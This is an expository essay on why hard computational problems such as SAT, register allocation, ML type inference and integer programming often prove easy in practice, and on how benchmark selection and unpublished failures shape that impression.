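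Some of the models were large, and one for a version of the Linux kernel had over 60,000 variables. Yet the solver needed little more than a second for the hardest model, and it did about as well with clause learning switched off. This was because most variables are unrestricted. A variable is unrestricted at some point in the search if the solver can still reach a solution whether it makes the variable true or false. The solver cannot choose the wrong value for such a variable, so it seldom has to backtrack. In one Linux model, about 5,700 variables were still unassigned after 500 steps, and roughly 4,700 of them were unrestricted.

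Liang and colleagues attribute the ease of solving these formulas to the models' many optional features. One small model with 684 variables has 2¹⁴² valid configurations. Standard simplifications alone solved 11 of the 15 models and left at most 53 variables in each of the others.

The tree structure does not make these feature models easy to solve. Liang and colleagues built small feature models that were very hard by taking a hard random formula and attaching its variables to a tree as optional features. Because the features are optional, the tree puts no constraints on those variables, and the solver still has to solve the original random formula.

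Careful design does not seem to be the cause either. Liang and colleagues describe earlier work in which solvers easily handled randomly generated feature models of up to 10,000 features. Another study used an evolutionary search to look for hard models and found none that were difficult for a SAT solver. No product designer had shaped these models, though their generators imitated real feature models to some degree. The results suggest that feature models are usually easy because they leave most choices open.

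Some selection remains in the questions. A company would notice if its product line allowed no valid product, so the answer to whether one exists is known before the solver starts. The 15 models also come from open-source systems software. Companies usually keep their large models confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether those are equally easy.

### Modular formulas that are hard

A high Q does not guarantee that a formula is easy, however strongly Q correlates with solving time. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, prove that SAT remains NP-hard even when restricted to formulas with Q arbitrarily close to 1.

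The proof starts with any formula F. Add a new variable x and, for every pair of variables y and z in F, the clause (x ∨ y ∨ z). Every variable now shares a clause with every other. Making x true satisfies all the new clauses, so the enlarged formula has a solution exactly when F has one. Next, make c copies of it, each with its own variables, and treat each copy as a group. All the lines fall inside groups and each group has 1/c of them, so

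Q = c × (1/c − 1/c²) = 1 − 1/c.

Combining a hundred copies of F gives a Q of 0.99. The combined formula has a solution exactly when F has one, so a fast method for highly modular formulas would be a fast method for all of SAT. The construction works because Q measures only how well the groups are separated, not how hard each group is to solve.

A formula made of a hundred copies of one problem is unrealistic, so Mull and colleagues also studied a random model that other researchers had proposed to imitate industrial formulas. The model divides the variables into groups of equal size. Each clause has a fixed probability of taking all its variables from one group, and otherwise takes each from a different group. Mull and colleagues proved that if the number of groups grows more slowly than n^(1/10), where n is the number of variables, CDCL almost always needs exponential time on the formulas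 that have no solution. These formulas can still be highly modular.

The condition on the number of groups is strict. For a million variables, n^(1/10) is about 4, while the industrial families that Ansótegui and colleagues measured averaged roughly 10 to 80 groups. This comparison is only rough because the theorem is about growth. Mull and colleagues found experimental signs that the result also holds with many more groups. They allow that modularity may still reduce solving times, even if it does not make them grow polynomially.

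Li and colleagues designed their hierarchical measures partly to exclude such cases. A hard random formula can be embedded in a large group or among the lines that join many groups, and there is less room for one when the groups are small and have few lines between them. They proved that a formula with a sufficiently good hierarchy contains no large expander, a kind of densely interconnected graph that the known proofs of hardness rely on. But they could still construct hard formulas with good hierarchical structure. These are much more contrived than the earlier counterexamples, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that their measures exclude far more of the hard cases.

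### Ciphers

Ciphers are a less contrived counterexample, because people design them and use them every day. Anyone with a message and its encrypted form can write a formula whose solution is the secret key. Ansótegui and colleagues measured competition formulas that included some from AES, the standard cipher for most internet traffic, and some from its predecessor, DES. The average Q was 0.80 for the AES formulas and 0.95 for the DES formulas, compared with 0.86 for planning problems.

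Solvers nevertheless do badly on cryptographic problems. Li and colleagues' collection also included attempts to reverse the hash functions SHA-1 and SHA-256. About 71% of its cryptographic formulas had no known answer, compared with about 13% of its verification formulas. No known attack, with or without a SAT solver, recovers the key of the full AES in a feasible time.

The design of AES suggests how a circuit can be both modular and hard. The cipher encrypts sixteen bytes at a time in ten or more nearly identical rounds. In each round, it replaces every byte using a fixed table, moves the bytes around and mixes them in groups of four. The wires of one round connect only to each other, to the neighbouring rounds and to the key, which is why the graph divides so well. But after two rounds, every byte depends on all sixteen original bytes. Cryptographers want this because it stops an attacker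 from working out the key one piece at a time.

So Q counts the lines between groups but ignores how much depends on them. The rounds of a cipher have few connections, but their interactions are not weak, so in Simon's terms a cipher is not nearly decomposable despite its high Q. This explanation is plausible but not established. Li and colleagues call the cryptographic formulas an outlier and write that neither their experiments nor any earlier ones make clear why these formulas are hard for CDCL.

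Cryptographers publish their designs, invite attacks and abandon the ciphers that fail, so the ciphers in use have been selected for hardness rather than easiness. Even if they are the exception that Barak described, they show that people can deliberately build hard instances out of small repeated parts, so modular construction alone doesn't make a formula easy.

### Proofdoors

Ansótegui and colleagues found evidence that a solver does not deal with one group at a time, which would be the simplest way for modularity to help. They kept the original division of each formula into groups and added the clauses that the solver had learnt and kept after 100,000 dead ends. Q fell from 0.96 to 0.63 for one family of hardware formulas, and from 0.85 to 0.42 for planning problems. A clause that stays inside a group cannot lower Q in this way, so many of the learnt clauses must connect different groups.

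Singh and colleagues have proposed that such connecting clauses explain why some formulas with no solution, such as the ones that describe a correct circuit, are easy. They divide the formula's clauses into a sequence of chunks and place a summary, which logicians call an interpolant, after each one. The summary follows from the chunks so far, mentions only variables that also occur in later chunks, and contradicts what remains. They call the chunks and summaries together a proofdoor.

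Suppose an engineer wants to confirm that an adder gives the same result for a + b and b + a. The formula describes two copies of the adder, one with its inputs swapped, and includes a clause stating that some output bit differs. The first chunk contains the gates for the lowest digit in both copies. It implies that the two output bits agree and that the two carries, c and c′, agree. Only the carries affect later digits, so the summary is (c ∨ ¬c′) ∧ (¬c ∨ c′), together with the clause about differing outputs, which is now one bit shorter. This summary and the chunk for the next digit imply that the next pair of carries agrees, and so on. After 64 digits, the clause about differing outputs is empty, which proves that the two results are always the same.

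A proofdoor counts as small if each chunk is narrow, if no summary has more than about n clauses, and if each clause of a summary depends on only a few clauses of the previous one. The width here is pathwidth, a stricter relative of treewidth that measures how far a graph is from being a path. If the chunks have width at most w, each summary clause depends on at most s earlier ones, and there are k chunks with at most c clauses in each summary, Singh and colleagues prove that the formula has a resolution proof of size at most about

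n · 3^(w+s) · k · c.

When w + s equals log₂ n, the factor 3^(w+s) is about n^1.6. If k and c are both around n, the proof has about n^4.6 steps, which is polynomial. The whole formula can be very wide, since only the separate chunks have to be narrow. This is the advantage over treewidth and the circuit widths that Prasad and colleagues measured.

Whole-number addition is narrow enough for the older methods too. The example that Singh and colleagues work out in detail is floating-point addition, in which each number has a string of digits and an exponent that fixes the position of the point. The circuit compares the exponents, shifts the digits of the smaller number into line, adds, and rounds the result. The formula for checking that a + b equals b + a has large pathwidth, but it has a small proofdoor. Swapping the inputs swaps the results of the comparison, so both copies select the same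 larger and smaller exponents. They then shift by the same amount, obtain the same sum and round it in the same way. Each summary records that the two copies agree on the wires leading to the next chunk. (The proof covers only positive numbers in standard form and leaves out special values such as infinity.)

These chunks follow the stages of the circuit, which seems to support Simon, but a designer's modules can also be the wrong chunks, as multiplication shows. Suppose the formula compares x × y with y × x, and one chunk is a complete multiplier. If the rest of the circuit comes first, the summary must be that this multiplier's output is wrong for its inputs. When y is 1, the correct output is x, so the summary must exclude every case in which the output equals x. Each clause can exclude only one such case, so an n-bit multiplier requires at least 2ⁿ clauses, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64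 bits. The summary is also exponentially large if the multiplier comes first.

Yet the formula has a short proof. Singh and colleagues adapt one by Paul Beame and Vincent Liew that handles both multipliers together, a few columns of digits at a time. The useful chunks therefore cross the boundary between the two multipliers, the most obvious division in the design.

Singh and colleagues prove that CDCL can refute, in polynomial time, any formula with a small proofdoor, but they assume a solver that always makes the right guess, restarts after every dead end and never discards a learnt clause. Real solvers guess by rules of thumb, and it is an open problem whether these lead to the short proof. It is also NP-hard to determine whether a formula with a given division into chunks has a proofdoor of a given size. No measure of this kind can be complete, because no algorithm can decide, for every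 program that generates a family of formulas, whether that family has short proofs.

The question being asked also largely explains why the floating-point formula has convenient summaries. The engineer compares a circuit with a copy of itself, so the two sides agree at every stage and each summary is just a list of matching wires. Intel's shift-and-multiply designs were equivalent too, but the checker did not confirm it until someone supplied intermediate designs. Whether a formula has a convenient sequence of summaries can therefore depend on what people ask about the design, and even a design with clear parts can lead to a formula without one.

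### Cause or correlation

To show that modular design makes formulas easy to solve, someone would have to change a formula's modularity and nothing else. Li and colleagues came closest with a program that builds artificial formulas from small random groups joined in a hierarchy. Increasing the smallest groups from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000. Adding a fifth level to a hierarchy of four raised it from 0.03 seconds to more than 5,000. But both changes also gave the formula more variables, so some of the increase may come from size. Li and colleagues also warn that their program's formulas do not fully represent real ones.

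A more informative test would be to build the same function twice, once in clearly separated parts and once without them, and give both versions to a solver. The closest comparison so far is from Intel, where optimised arithmetic circuits were harder to check than plain ones, as we would expect if modular design made formulas easier. But there were few cases, and optimisation changes more than the division into parts.

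This evidence establishes that industrial formulas are far more modular than random ones, and there are good explanations for why some narrow kinds of formula are easy. Feature models are easy because they contain optional features, and formulas comparing two copies of an adder are easy because the copies agree at every stage. Neither explanation is that engineers made the design modular. In general, modular design has so far only been shown to correlate with easiness, and among application formulas the correlation is weak when modularity is measured by Q.

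Simon's reversal also remains open. An engineer who cannot divide a system into parts may never finish designing it, and then no formula will describe it. Measuring more existing formulas, however carefully, cannot show how hard the formulas for those unfinished designs would be.

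## Computer programs that compilers can analyse

Nobody can examine the designs that engineers failed to finish, but a programming language's grammar defines every program anyone could write in it. Theorists can prove what holds for all of these programs and then compare that with the code people actually write. They have done so for two tasks that compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, perform routinely.

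### Sharing registers

A processor works on values held in registers, a small set of very fast storage slots. Common x86 processors typically have 16. The compiler has to choose a register for each variable, and two variables can share one only if the program never needs both values at the same time. If we draw a point for each variable and a line between any two that can't share a register, the task is to colour the points, using one colour per register, so that no two joined points have the same colour. If there aren't enough colours, the compiler "spills" a variable by keeping it in main memory, which is much slower.

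Assigning registers is easy for code that runs straight from top to bottom. The program needs each variable for one unbroken stretch, so the compiler can give each new variable any register that is free at that point. Loops are harder. Suppose five variables follow one another round a loop, each overlapping the next and the fifth overlapping the first. The program never needs more than two values at once, but two registers aren't enough, because a ring of five points needs three colours.

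In 1981 Gregory Chaitin and his co-authors showed that the task is NP-complete in this form. Bouchez, Darte and colleagues explain in *Register Allocation* that the proof works because any graph can be the conflict graph of some program. For a given graph, one such program has a block of code for each pair of variables that should conflict, which sets both of them, and a final block for each variable, which reads it. Depending on the input, the program enters one of the pair blocks and then jumps to the final block of either variable. Both values have to be kept until the jump, so the two variables in each of these pairs conflict, and no other pairs do.

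The jumps in this program connect the final blocks in the same pattern as the conflict graph, with a pair block in the middle of each line. A tangled conflict graph therefore requires tangled jumps, which many languages don't allow.

### What the grammar rules out

A program's control-flow graph has a point for each statement and a line wherever execution can pass from one statement to another. Mikkel Thorup proved in 1998 that this graph has small treewidth if the program doesn't use "goto", which jumps to any labelled place.

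*The Treewidth of Java Programs* (Gustedt, Mæhle and Telle, 2002) explains why. Plain branches and loops have one entrance and one exit, so they nest inside each other and the treewidth is at most 2. A "break" statement, which leaves a loop early, disrupts this nesting. But every break in a given loop leads to the statement just after the loop, so an algorithm that works through the graph piece by piece only has to keep track of that one extra statement while it is inside the loop. Breaks therefore add at most one to the treewidth, however many there are. The same holds for "continue", which returns to the start of the loop, for "return", which leaves the whole function, and for short-circuit evaluation, in which the program skips the second half of "A or B" once A is true.

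| Language | Constructs that spoil the nesting | Thorup's bound on treewidth |
|---|---|---|
| Algol and Pascal, without goto | short-circuit evaluation | 3 |
| Modula-2, which has no goto | the above, early exits from loops, early returns | 5 |
| C, without goto | the above and continue | 6 |

The bound for C was slightly too low. Cai, Goharshady and colleagues (2026) report in *Series-Parallel-Loop Decompositions of Control-flow Graphs* that later work found a treewidth of 7 in some variants of C, and they use 7 as the limit for structured programs in general. The correction doesn't change Thorup's result on registers, because his method needs at most ⌊k/2 + 1⌋ times the optimal number of registers for treewidth k, which is four times the optimum whether k is 6 or 7. For arbitrary graphs, no fast method can guarantee any constant factor unless P = NP. Bodlaender, Gustedt and Telle give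 an exact algorithm in *Linear-time register allocation for a fixed number of registers*. For any fixed number of registers, it finds an allocation without spilling, if one exists, in time proportional to the length of the program.

However, small treewidth does not fully explain why compilers coped in practice. A linear-time algorithm can still be too slow if the constant factor is large, and according to Cai and colleagues, exact methods could previously handle only 8 registers. Their method handles up to 20, making it the first to cover x86. It replaces treewidth with a grammar that joins smaller graphs in series, in parallel or in a loop to generate exactly the control-flow graphs that goto-free programs can have. Treewidth is less precise, because some graphs with small treewidth cannot come from any goto-free program. One example is a graph made of separate groups of six points, with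 all the points in each group joined to each other, which has a treewidth of only 5.

Before 2026, compilers for these processors had to rely on approximate methods. This was acceptable because a poor allocation makes a program slower but not incorrect. Register allocation seems easy partly because people accept answers that are good enough.

### Java's labels

Java has no goto, but a programmer can label a loop and then break out of it, or continue it, from any loop nested inside. Gustedt and colleagues proved that these jumps can make treewidth arbitrarily large. Each labelled loop provides two targets for jumps, its start and the statement after it, so k labelled loops provide 2k targets. In their construction, adding the innermost loop and the code just after it gives 2k + 2 pieces, each directly connected to every other. The treewidth is therefore at least 2k + 1, or 21 for ten labelled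 loops.

They then computed an upper bound on the treewidth of each method (Java's term for a function) in real code, leaving labelled jumps aside. The average was 2.7 for 9,387 methods from Java's standard library and 2.58 for 3,135 methods from applications. Nearly all the methods had a treewidth of 2 or 3. Only one library method reached 5. It contained a loop around an if-statement with a short-circuit condition, a continue in one branch and a break in the other.

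About 0.13% of the library methods, or roughly a dozen, contained labelled jumps. So the language permits arbitrarily large treewidth, but programmers hardly ever use the feature that would produce it. The sample is over twenty years old, and it may favour tidy, published code because Gustedt and colleagues chose applications whose source code they could find, mostly through search engines. But that bias would have to be very strong to hide a common habit of writing tangled loops.

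These results separate the ease that comes from a language's rules from the ease that comes from programmers' habits. In Modula-2, the rules guarantee small treewidth for every program. In Java, small treewidth depends on programmers' habit of avoiding labels, and in C on their habit of avoiding goto. Even where the rules limit treewidth, habit keeps it well below the limit. An algorithm that takes n · 2ᵏ steps at treewidth k takes 8n steps at treewidth 3, rather than 128n at treewidth 7.

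The rules have a human origin too. Edsger Dijkstra famously argued that goto makes programs hard for people to understand, and the designers of Modula-2 and Java left it out. This resembles the design filter, except that the designers applied it once, to the language itself, to help human readers, and it now covers every program in the language, whether a person or a machine writes it.

### Types that keep squaring

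The second task is type inference in ML, a programming language from the late 1970s that influenced OCaml and Haskell. A type is the kind of value an expression has, such as a whole number or a list of words. In many languages the programmer has to declare types, but an ML compiler works them out by setting up and solving equations between unknown types. If the equations have no solution, the compiler rejects the program.

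ML also lets a programmer define a function once with "let" and use it on values of different types. For example, a function that returns its input unchanged works on both numbers and text. To allow this, the compiler makes a new copy of the function's type for each use, and this copying can produce an enormous type even in a short program.

The standard example is in Benjamin Pierce's textbook *Types and Programming Languages* (2002), and mhyee has posted a copy of it online. The first function makes a pair, f₀(x) = (x, x), and each later function applies the previous one twice, fₖ₊₁(y) = fₖ(fₖ(y)). So f₁(y) is ((y, y), (y, y)), which contains four copies of y. If fₖ turns one copy into N, then applying it twice turns one copy into N². The number of copies in the result's type is therefore squared at each step:

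| Function | Copies of the input's type in the result's type |
|---|---|
| f₀ | 2 |
| f₁ | 4 |
| f₂ | 16 |
| f₃ | 256 |
| f₄ | 65,536 |
| f₅ | 4,294,967,296 |

In general there are 2^(2ᵏ) copies. Mairson (1990), in *Deciding ML Typability is Complete for Deterministic Exponential Time*, ran a version of this program that went up to f₄. On a workstation of the time, the compiler used over two minutes of processor time and 60 megabytes of memory, and had printed 173 pages of the type when Mairson stopped it.

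A compiler can save most of this space by storing each repeated part once and pointing to it twice. The type of f₅'s result then needs 32 stored pairs instead of over four billion copies. But the number of pairs still doubles with each new function, so f₃₀ would need more than a billion.

Mairson proved that a compiler can't, in general, quickly determine whether a program has a type at all, even if it doesn't have to write the type out. He showed how to translate any Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, into an ML program that carries out the machine's computation in its types. A pair of type variables represents "true" if the equations force them to be equal and "false" if they may differ. One function performs a single step of the machine, and n definitions of the kind above apply it 2ⁿ times. If the machine rejects its input, the last line forces two incompatible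 types to be equal, so the program has a type exactly when the machine accepts.

This makes ML type inference complete for exponential time: it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time and is itself one of them. Kfoury, Tiuryn and Urzyczyn (1989), in *ML Type-Checking is DEXP-complete*, announced the same result by a different method. Unlike NP-hardness, this result proves that ML type inference has no fast general algorithm, because mathematicians have proved that some exponential-time problems have none. We only believe that this is true of SAT.

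### Why ML programmers did not notice

ML compilers had been working well for about a decade by then, and Mairson recounts that this led people to believe, wrongly, that type inference always takes polynomial time. Even specialists generalised from ordinary programs to all programs. In *complexity of ML typing*, John Mitchell withdrew his claim, made in a 1988 paper, that inference takes linear time, calling it a gross error.

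Programmers were right that ML type inference is usually fast in practice. Kanellakis, Mairson and Mitchell (1990), in *Unification and ML Type Reconstruction*, contrast their exponential bounds with practical evidence that type inference does not slow compilers much. Kuan and MacQueen, in *Efficient ML Type Inference Using Ranked Type Variables*, report that well-engineered ML type checkers run in approximately linear time.

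Henglein (1989), in *On Polymorphic Type Inference and Semi-Unification*, offered the explanation that "real programs have small types", and proved that inference takes polynomial time when they do. McAllester (1996), in *Hindley-Milner type inference in pseudo-linear time*, showed that inference takes nearly linear time when a program's types are limited both in how many inputs a function can take and in how deeply functions that take other functions as inputs can be nested. Pottier and Rémy, in *The Essence of ML Type Inference*, add that programmers don't nest definitions deeply inside other definitions. They also note that ML lets programmers name a complex data structure, which gives it a short type such as "list of X". Some programs, particularly object-oriented ones in OCaml, have larger types, which put more strain on the compiler.

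These theorems show that small types are enough to make inference fast. ML's grammar doesn't require small types, but in practice people write programs that have them. A likely reason is that programmers use types as documentation and have to read them in error messages, and a type that fills 173 pages is unreadable. Programmers would also probably rewrite code that made the compiler stall, just as engineers revise a circuit that the solver cannot check, so the slow version would never appear in a collection of finished programs.

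Mairson considered replacing this informal picture with an average over all programs, but could not say which probability distribution would be realistic.

### Programs with other authors

Guarantees that come from a language's rules would still hold if something other than a person wrote the code. Every program that a Modula-2 compiler accepts has a control-flow graph of treewidth at most 5, even if another program generated it at random. Programmers' habits might not carry over. A generator does not have to read its own output, so it need not avoid labelled jumps or large types, although one that imitates human code would probably avoid them too. Mairson's proof already contains a generator of hard programs, a mechanical translation from Turing machines to ML that a colleague of his described as just a compiler.

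There is little evidence on how much difference this makes in practice. Gustedt and colleagues give no separate figures for machine-generated or obfuscated code, and the explanations for ML are based on experience with programs that people wrote.

Language designers can require what programmers already do by habit, but this has drawbacks. Requiring programmers to declare all types is the conventional remedy for problems with type inference, according to Henglein, but it gives up the convenience that made ML attractive. Limiting how deeply "let" definitions can nest would guarantee that type inference runs in polynomial time, but Mairson thought the limit arbitrary.

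A rule can also make a task easy by making the answer worse. A programmer can rewrite any program that uses goto as one big loop that contains all the blocks and uses a variable to select the next one. The new control-flow graph has small treewidth. But if a programmer rewrites the program built above from pair blocks and final blocks this way, the compiler can no longer determine which block follows which, so it has to assume that the program may need any of the variables each time the loop restarts. All the variables then conflict, and the compiler quickly finds that each needs its own register, even if three registers were enough for the original program. The rewriting hides the information needed to answer the hard question of whether three are enough.

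The guarantee for goto-free code also covers only the order in which statements can run, not the values they compute. Goto-free programs can compute anything a computer can, so no algorithm can determine for every such program whether it ever stops. Engineers who check software need to know about the values, so the formulas they give to a SAT solver have to describe those values too. A program's control-flow graph having small treewidth therefore does not imply that these formulas do.

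## Which optimisation instances are collected and reported

Researchers test solvers on collections of instances because no set of rules generates all the optimisation problems that people might have. The solvers' published success rates therefore depend on how instances get into those collections.

Many of these instances are integer programs. The task in an integer program is to maximise or minimise a weighted sum of some quantities, subject to limits on other weighted sums, when at least some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose a van can carry 10 kg, and the waiting parcels are one of 6 kg worth €9 and two of 5 kg worth €7 each. A solver first allows fractions of parcels, which gives a much easier problem called the relaxation. The most valuable load is then the whole 6 kg parcel and four-fifths of a 5 kg one, worth €14.60, so no load of whole parcels can be worth more. The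 two 5 kg parcels are worth €14, and since every parcel's value is a whole number of euros, this load is optimal. Often the gap between the relaxation's value and the best whole-number solution is too wide to prove optimality this way. The solver then adds constraints that rule out fractional answers, or splits the problem into one version with a certain parcel on the van and one without it, and repeated splitting can take exponential time.

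### Problems and algorithms that suit each other

*Testing Heuristics* (Hooker, 1995) explains how a collection of test problems can become biased without anyone intending it. A test problem usually first appears in a paper that introduces a new algorithm. The paper would not have appeared if the algorithm had done badly on most of its problems, so problems that existing algorithms handle well are more likely to become standard. The standard problems then favour certain algorithms. A new method with different strengths does badly on them, and its inventor is likely to dismiss it and publish nothing.

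Hooker's example was linear programming, which is integer programming without the whole-number requirement. Interior-point methods became a serious rival to the older simplex method. He cites a suggestion by Lustig, Marsten and Shanno that researchers might have judged interior-point methods too unpromising to pursue if the methods had arrived a couple of years later, after simplex programs had improved rapidly.

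Lipton's correspondent suspected that the solved instances were easy. On Hooker's account, a high success rate requires only that they be easy for the algorithms in use, which might fail on other instances that are no harder in themselves. Hooker described this mechanism but did not measure how large its effect is. He also doubted that anyone could recognise a representative set of problems, because companies keep many of theirs secret and new ones constantly emerge.

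### From 5,721 submissions to 240 benchmark instances

MIPLIB, the standard library of test instances for integer programming, dates from 1992. In *MIPLIB 2017*, Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues (2019) documented how they chose the instances for its sixth edition.

| Stage | Instances left |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 5,721 |
| After removing those that simple preprocessing solved or left with no whole-number variables | 5,666 |
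| After thinning large groups of similar instances | 2,182 |
| Chosen for the collection | 1,065 |
| Of these, suitable for benchmarking | 499 |
| Chosen for the benchmark set | 240 |

Before choosing among the submissions, they ran eight solvers on each one, for up to four hours per solver. All eight finished 1,155 instances, and none finished 1,969. Only 66% of the submissions were finished by at least one solver.

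An instance could enter the benchmark set only if at least one solver had finished it within the four hours. That rule excluded 1,958 instances, and it guarantees a success rate of 100% for the best solver on each instance. Another rule excluded 741 instances as too easy, because the median solver needed no more than ten seconds. Most of the other rules removed instances on which rounding errors could make the answer ambiguous, or which not every solver could read. (Some instances broke several rules.)

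Excluding the unsolved instances is reasonable because the benchmark set exists to compare the speed of solvers, and an instance that no solver finishes adds little to that comparison. Four instances in the 2003 edition were still unsolved 15 years later. Gleixner and colleagues warn against using average performance on the benchmark set to choose a solver for a particular application. That average would be an even worse guide to how often integer programs are tractable.

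The larger collection allows unsolved instances, but its selection still favoured solvable ones. The team chose the collection by solving an integer program that gave instances suitable for benchmarking twice the weight of others. Suitable instances made up about 40% of the pool after preprocessing and 47% of the collection.

Some filters had already favoured hard instances among the submissions, so the 34% that no solver finished is not the failure rate of everyday work either. According to MIPLIB's timeline, the public call was for a "new and challenging" library. Nearly 50 instances came from the user support of two commercial solvers, where customers presumably sent them because something had gone wrong. Others came from NEOS, a free online service that solved more than a million integer programs between 2014 and 2016. The contributors of one batch started with 14,571 NEOS instances that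 users had written in a particular modelling language and that had taken more than five minutes. They dropped suspected duplicates and instances of unusual size, which left 6,531, and then sampled 710 from groups of similar instances. The five-minute rule removed easy instances, but dropping unusual sizes may also have removed some of the hardest.

### Two hundred cities on a triangle

If Hooker is right, a solver with an excellent record should fail on some small instances of an unfamiliar kind. The travelling salesman problem is an example. Its standard collection, TSPLIB, has 111 instances with between 14 and 85,900 cities, and researchers know an optimal tour for each. The 85,900-city instance is the largest that Concorde, the leading exact solver for this problem, has solved.

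Concorde treats the travelling salesman problem as an integer program. Each pair of cities has a variable that is 1 if the tour goes directly between them and 0 if it doesn't. In the relaxation, the variable can be a fraction. The values at each city have to add up to 2, for one arrival and one departure. The values among any smaller group of k cities can add up to at most k − 1, which prevents separate loops.

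Hougardy and Zhong (2018), in *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem*, built instances for which this relaxation is a poor guide. Draw an equilateral triangle, join each corner to the centre, and place cities at regular intervals along the six lines. With about 200 cities, Concorde needs several days of processor time, over a million times longer than for TSPLIB instances of similar size. Hougardy and Zhong fitted the average running time for N cities, in seconds, with

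0.480 · 1.0724ᴺ,

which doubles with about every ten extra cities. The formula gives 17 days for 214 cities, 216 days for 250 and 3 × 10²² years for 1,000, though they call these estimates very rough. On TSPLIB instances with up to 1,000 cities, their slowest run took 129 seconds.

The difficulty comes from the places where three lines meet. A tour enters and leaves each city once, so it cannot continue along all three lines. The relaxation can take one city from the end of each line and give it a full connection along its own line and half a connection to each of the other two cities. Each city then has a total of 2. In this way the relaxation covers the whole drawing at roughly the cost of tracing every line once. If the triangle's side has length n, that cost is about

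3n + 3n/√3.

A real tour has to join the line ends in pairs. Three ends meet at each of the four junctions, so one is left over every time, and connecting these leftover ends adds about the length of one side and one inner line:

4n + 4n/√3.

For a side of length 1,000, the relaxation gives about 4,700 and the best tour is about 6,300. Hougardy and Zhong prove that the ratio of the best tour's length to the relaxation's value tends to 4/3 as the instances grow. Researchers conjecture that no instance has a ratio above 4/3 if the direct route between two cities is never longer than a detour. Concorde therefore has to close a wide gap before it can prove that a tour is the shortest.

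But the wide gap cannot be the whole explanation, because Concorde solves another family of instances, with cities on three parallel lines, roughly a hundred times faster, even though their ratio approaches the same limit. The proof for the triangles also covers only instances in which a side has at most one and a half times as many intervals as an inner line, and the slowest instances of about 200 cities have more than four times as many.

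Concorde is slow on these instances, but they are not intrinsically hard. Hougardy and Zhong point out that an algorithm that exploits the special layout can solve both families in polynomial time. Their experiment therefore supports Hooker's view that success depends on how well the solver matches the instance. It doesn't show how often such mismatches arise, because they searched for the shapes that took Concorde longest. Still, the layout is not bizarre, since holes drilled at regular intervals along a braced triangular frame would produce it.

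Tests on random cities would not have revealed the problem. *Solving the Clustered Traveling Salesman Problem via TSP methods* (2020) recounts Hoos and Stützle's finding that Concorde's median running time on uniformly scattered cities grows roughly as 1.24^√N, where N is the number of cities. Going from 200 to 1,000 cities therefore multiplies the time by about 43. On the triangles, the fitted formula gives a factor of about 10²⁴ for the same increase. The 2020 paper adds that its authors knew of no study of Concorde on sharply clustered cities, although towns, shops and customers often form clusters.

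Instances closer to practice can also be hard to solve. *Using a Hamiltonian cycle problem algorithm to assist in solving difficult instances* (2017) presents the first proven optimal tour for an instance, open since 2002, whose cities are transistor positions on a chip. The method combined Concorde with an algorithm for the Hamiltonian cycle problem. According to the paper, modern programs often find the best tour through tens of thousands of cities, but proving it optimal is typically much harder.

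Many users don't need that proof. In a 2021 post on his blog, Computational Complexity, Fortnow mentioned a shortest tour of nearly 50,000 British pubs. A reader pointed out that a nearly shortest tour is still useful, whereas a factorisation can't be approximate. Compilers also benefit from accepting a slightly wasteful use of registers. Even the triangle instances may be easy for a driver who only wants a good route.

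### Failures that nobody publishes

Fortnow returned to the subject in *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024), another post on Computational Complexity. Heuristica is Impagliazzo's name for a world where P ≠ NP but NP-complete problems are easy on average. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, so it would be impossible in Heuristica. Fortnow concluded that the definition does not fit the Optiland he thinks we live in, and he asked for a new definition, perhaps of a world called "Practica". SAT researchers had suggested to him that the hard problems are the ones designed to be hard, but he did not know how to express this mathematically.

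One reader of the post replied that "hard in practice" is often a sociological matter. Small, recognisable formulas that SAT solvers cannot handle are easy to write, but solver developers ignore them because they don't occur in industrial instances. People who have to express a problem as a formula, in turn, avoid those patterns because solvers handle them badly, which gives developers even less reason to care. In this account, industrial instances are partly shaped by what solvers can already handle.

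Hooker's mechanism also applies to how a problem is encoded. Changing the encoding differs from revising a circuit until a solver can check it, because the circuit and the question can both stay the same. If another encoding works, the original question was tractable, and the record omits only a failed attempt. Leaving out failed encodings hides a real limit only when every encoding fails or when the user changes the question to get an answer.

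Another reader said that SAT solvers often fail in practice and that people tend not to publish the failures. A failure isn't newsworthy by itself, and its cause is hard to find. It becomes publishable only if it belongs to a more general phenomenon. Hougardy and Zhong's paper qualifies because it offers a family of instances and a theorem about them, while an engineer with one schedule that is hard to solve has nothing comparable to report. The reader gave no figures, so the comment is testimony about how researchers behave, and the number of unpublished failures remains unknown.

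Jeremy Kun gives a detailed account of such failures in Halfspace's *NP-hard does not mean easy* (2023). He used integer programming solvers at Google to plan the building and management of data centres. His team hoped to put everything in one model but quickly reached the limits of what the best solvers could do in about 12 hours. The decisions also involved quantities ranging from the cost of a single memory stick to the power use of all the company's data centres. Such large differences in size cause rounding errors, which can send the solver into the wrong parts of the search.

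The team split the model into smaller ones and solved those. They could no longer guarantee the best overall plan, because an early decision for the whole company can rule out better choices later. A list of the solver's final runs would include the solved smaller models but omit the original problem.

Kun describes another way that hard instances can come to look easy. Users set how far from the optimum the solver's answer may be, and the solver stops once it can prove that its answer is within that distance. In his experience, the exponential growth in solving time comes from the last 0.01%. A small tolerance can hide that growth, but it can also hide bad decisions that add little to the total. At Google, the teams responsible for those smaller decisions complained that the decisions were stupid.

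His other examples come from different fields. The developers of PubGrub, a program that chooses compatible versions of software packages, rewrote CDCL from scratch with rules specific to packages because existing solvers were too slow to use unchanged. Researchers scheduling patrols against poachers found that integer programming solvers could not handle problems as large as theirs, so they developed methods that divide the problem. In these cases people eventually got useful answers, but a count of solved instances does not include the extra work required.

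### Instances that libraries keep open

The reporting filter is far from complete, because libraries also include instances that solvers have not solved. The 2010 edition of MIPLIB had 87 benchmark instances that solvers could handle at the time and a separate challenge set of 164, many of them unsolved, according to *miplib 2010 mixed integer programming library version 5*. QOBLIB, a newer library that also accepts results from quantum computers, lists 348 of its 989 instances as open in its *Benchmark data* and invites users to submit "a useful negative result".

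Gleixner and colleagues report that 134 instances in the 2010 edition of MIPLIB initially had no solution proven optimal, and that only 70 still had none by the end of 2018. Some of the others were solved with better general software. According to the MIPLIB update notes for that edition, a newer version of a commercial solver took about two minutes on vpphard2, which had previously counted as hard. Another instance, ns1663818, took a solver about ten days.

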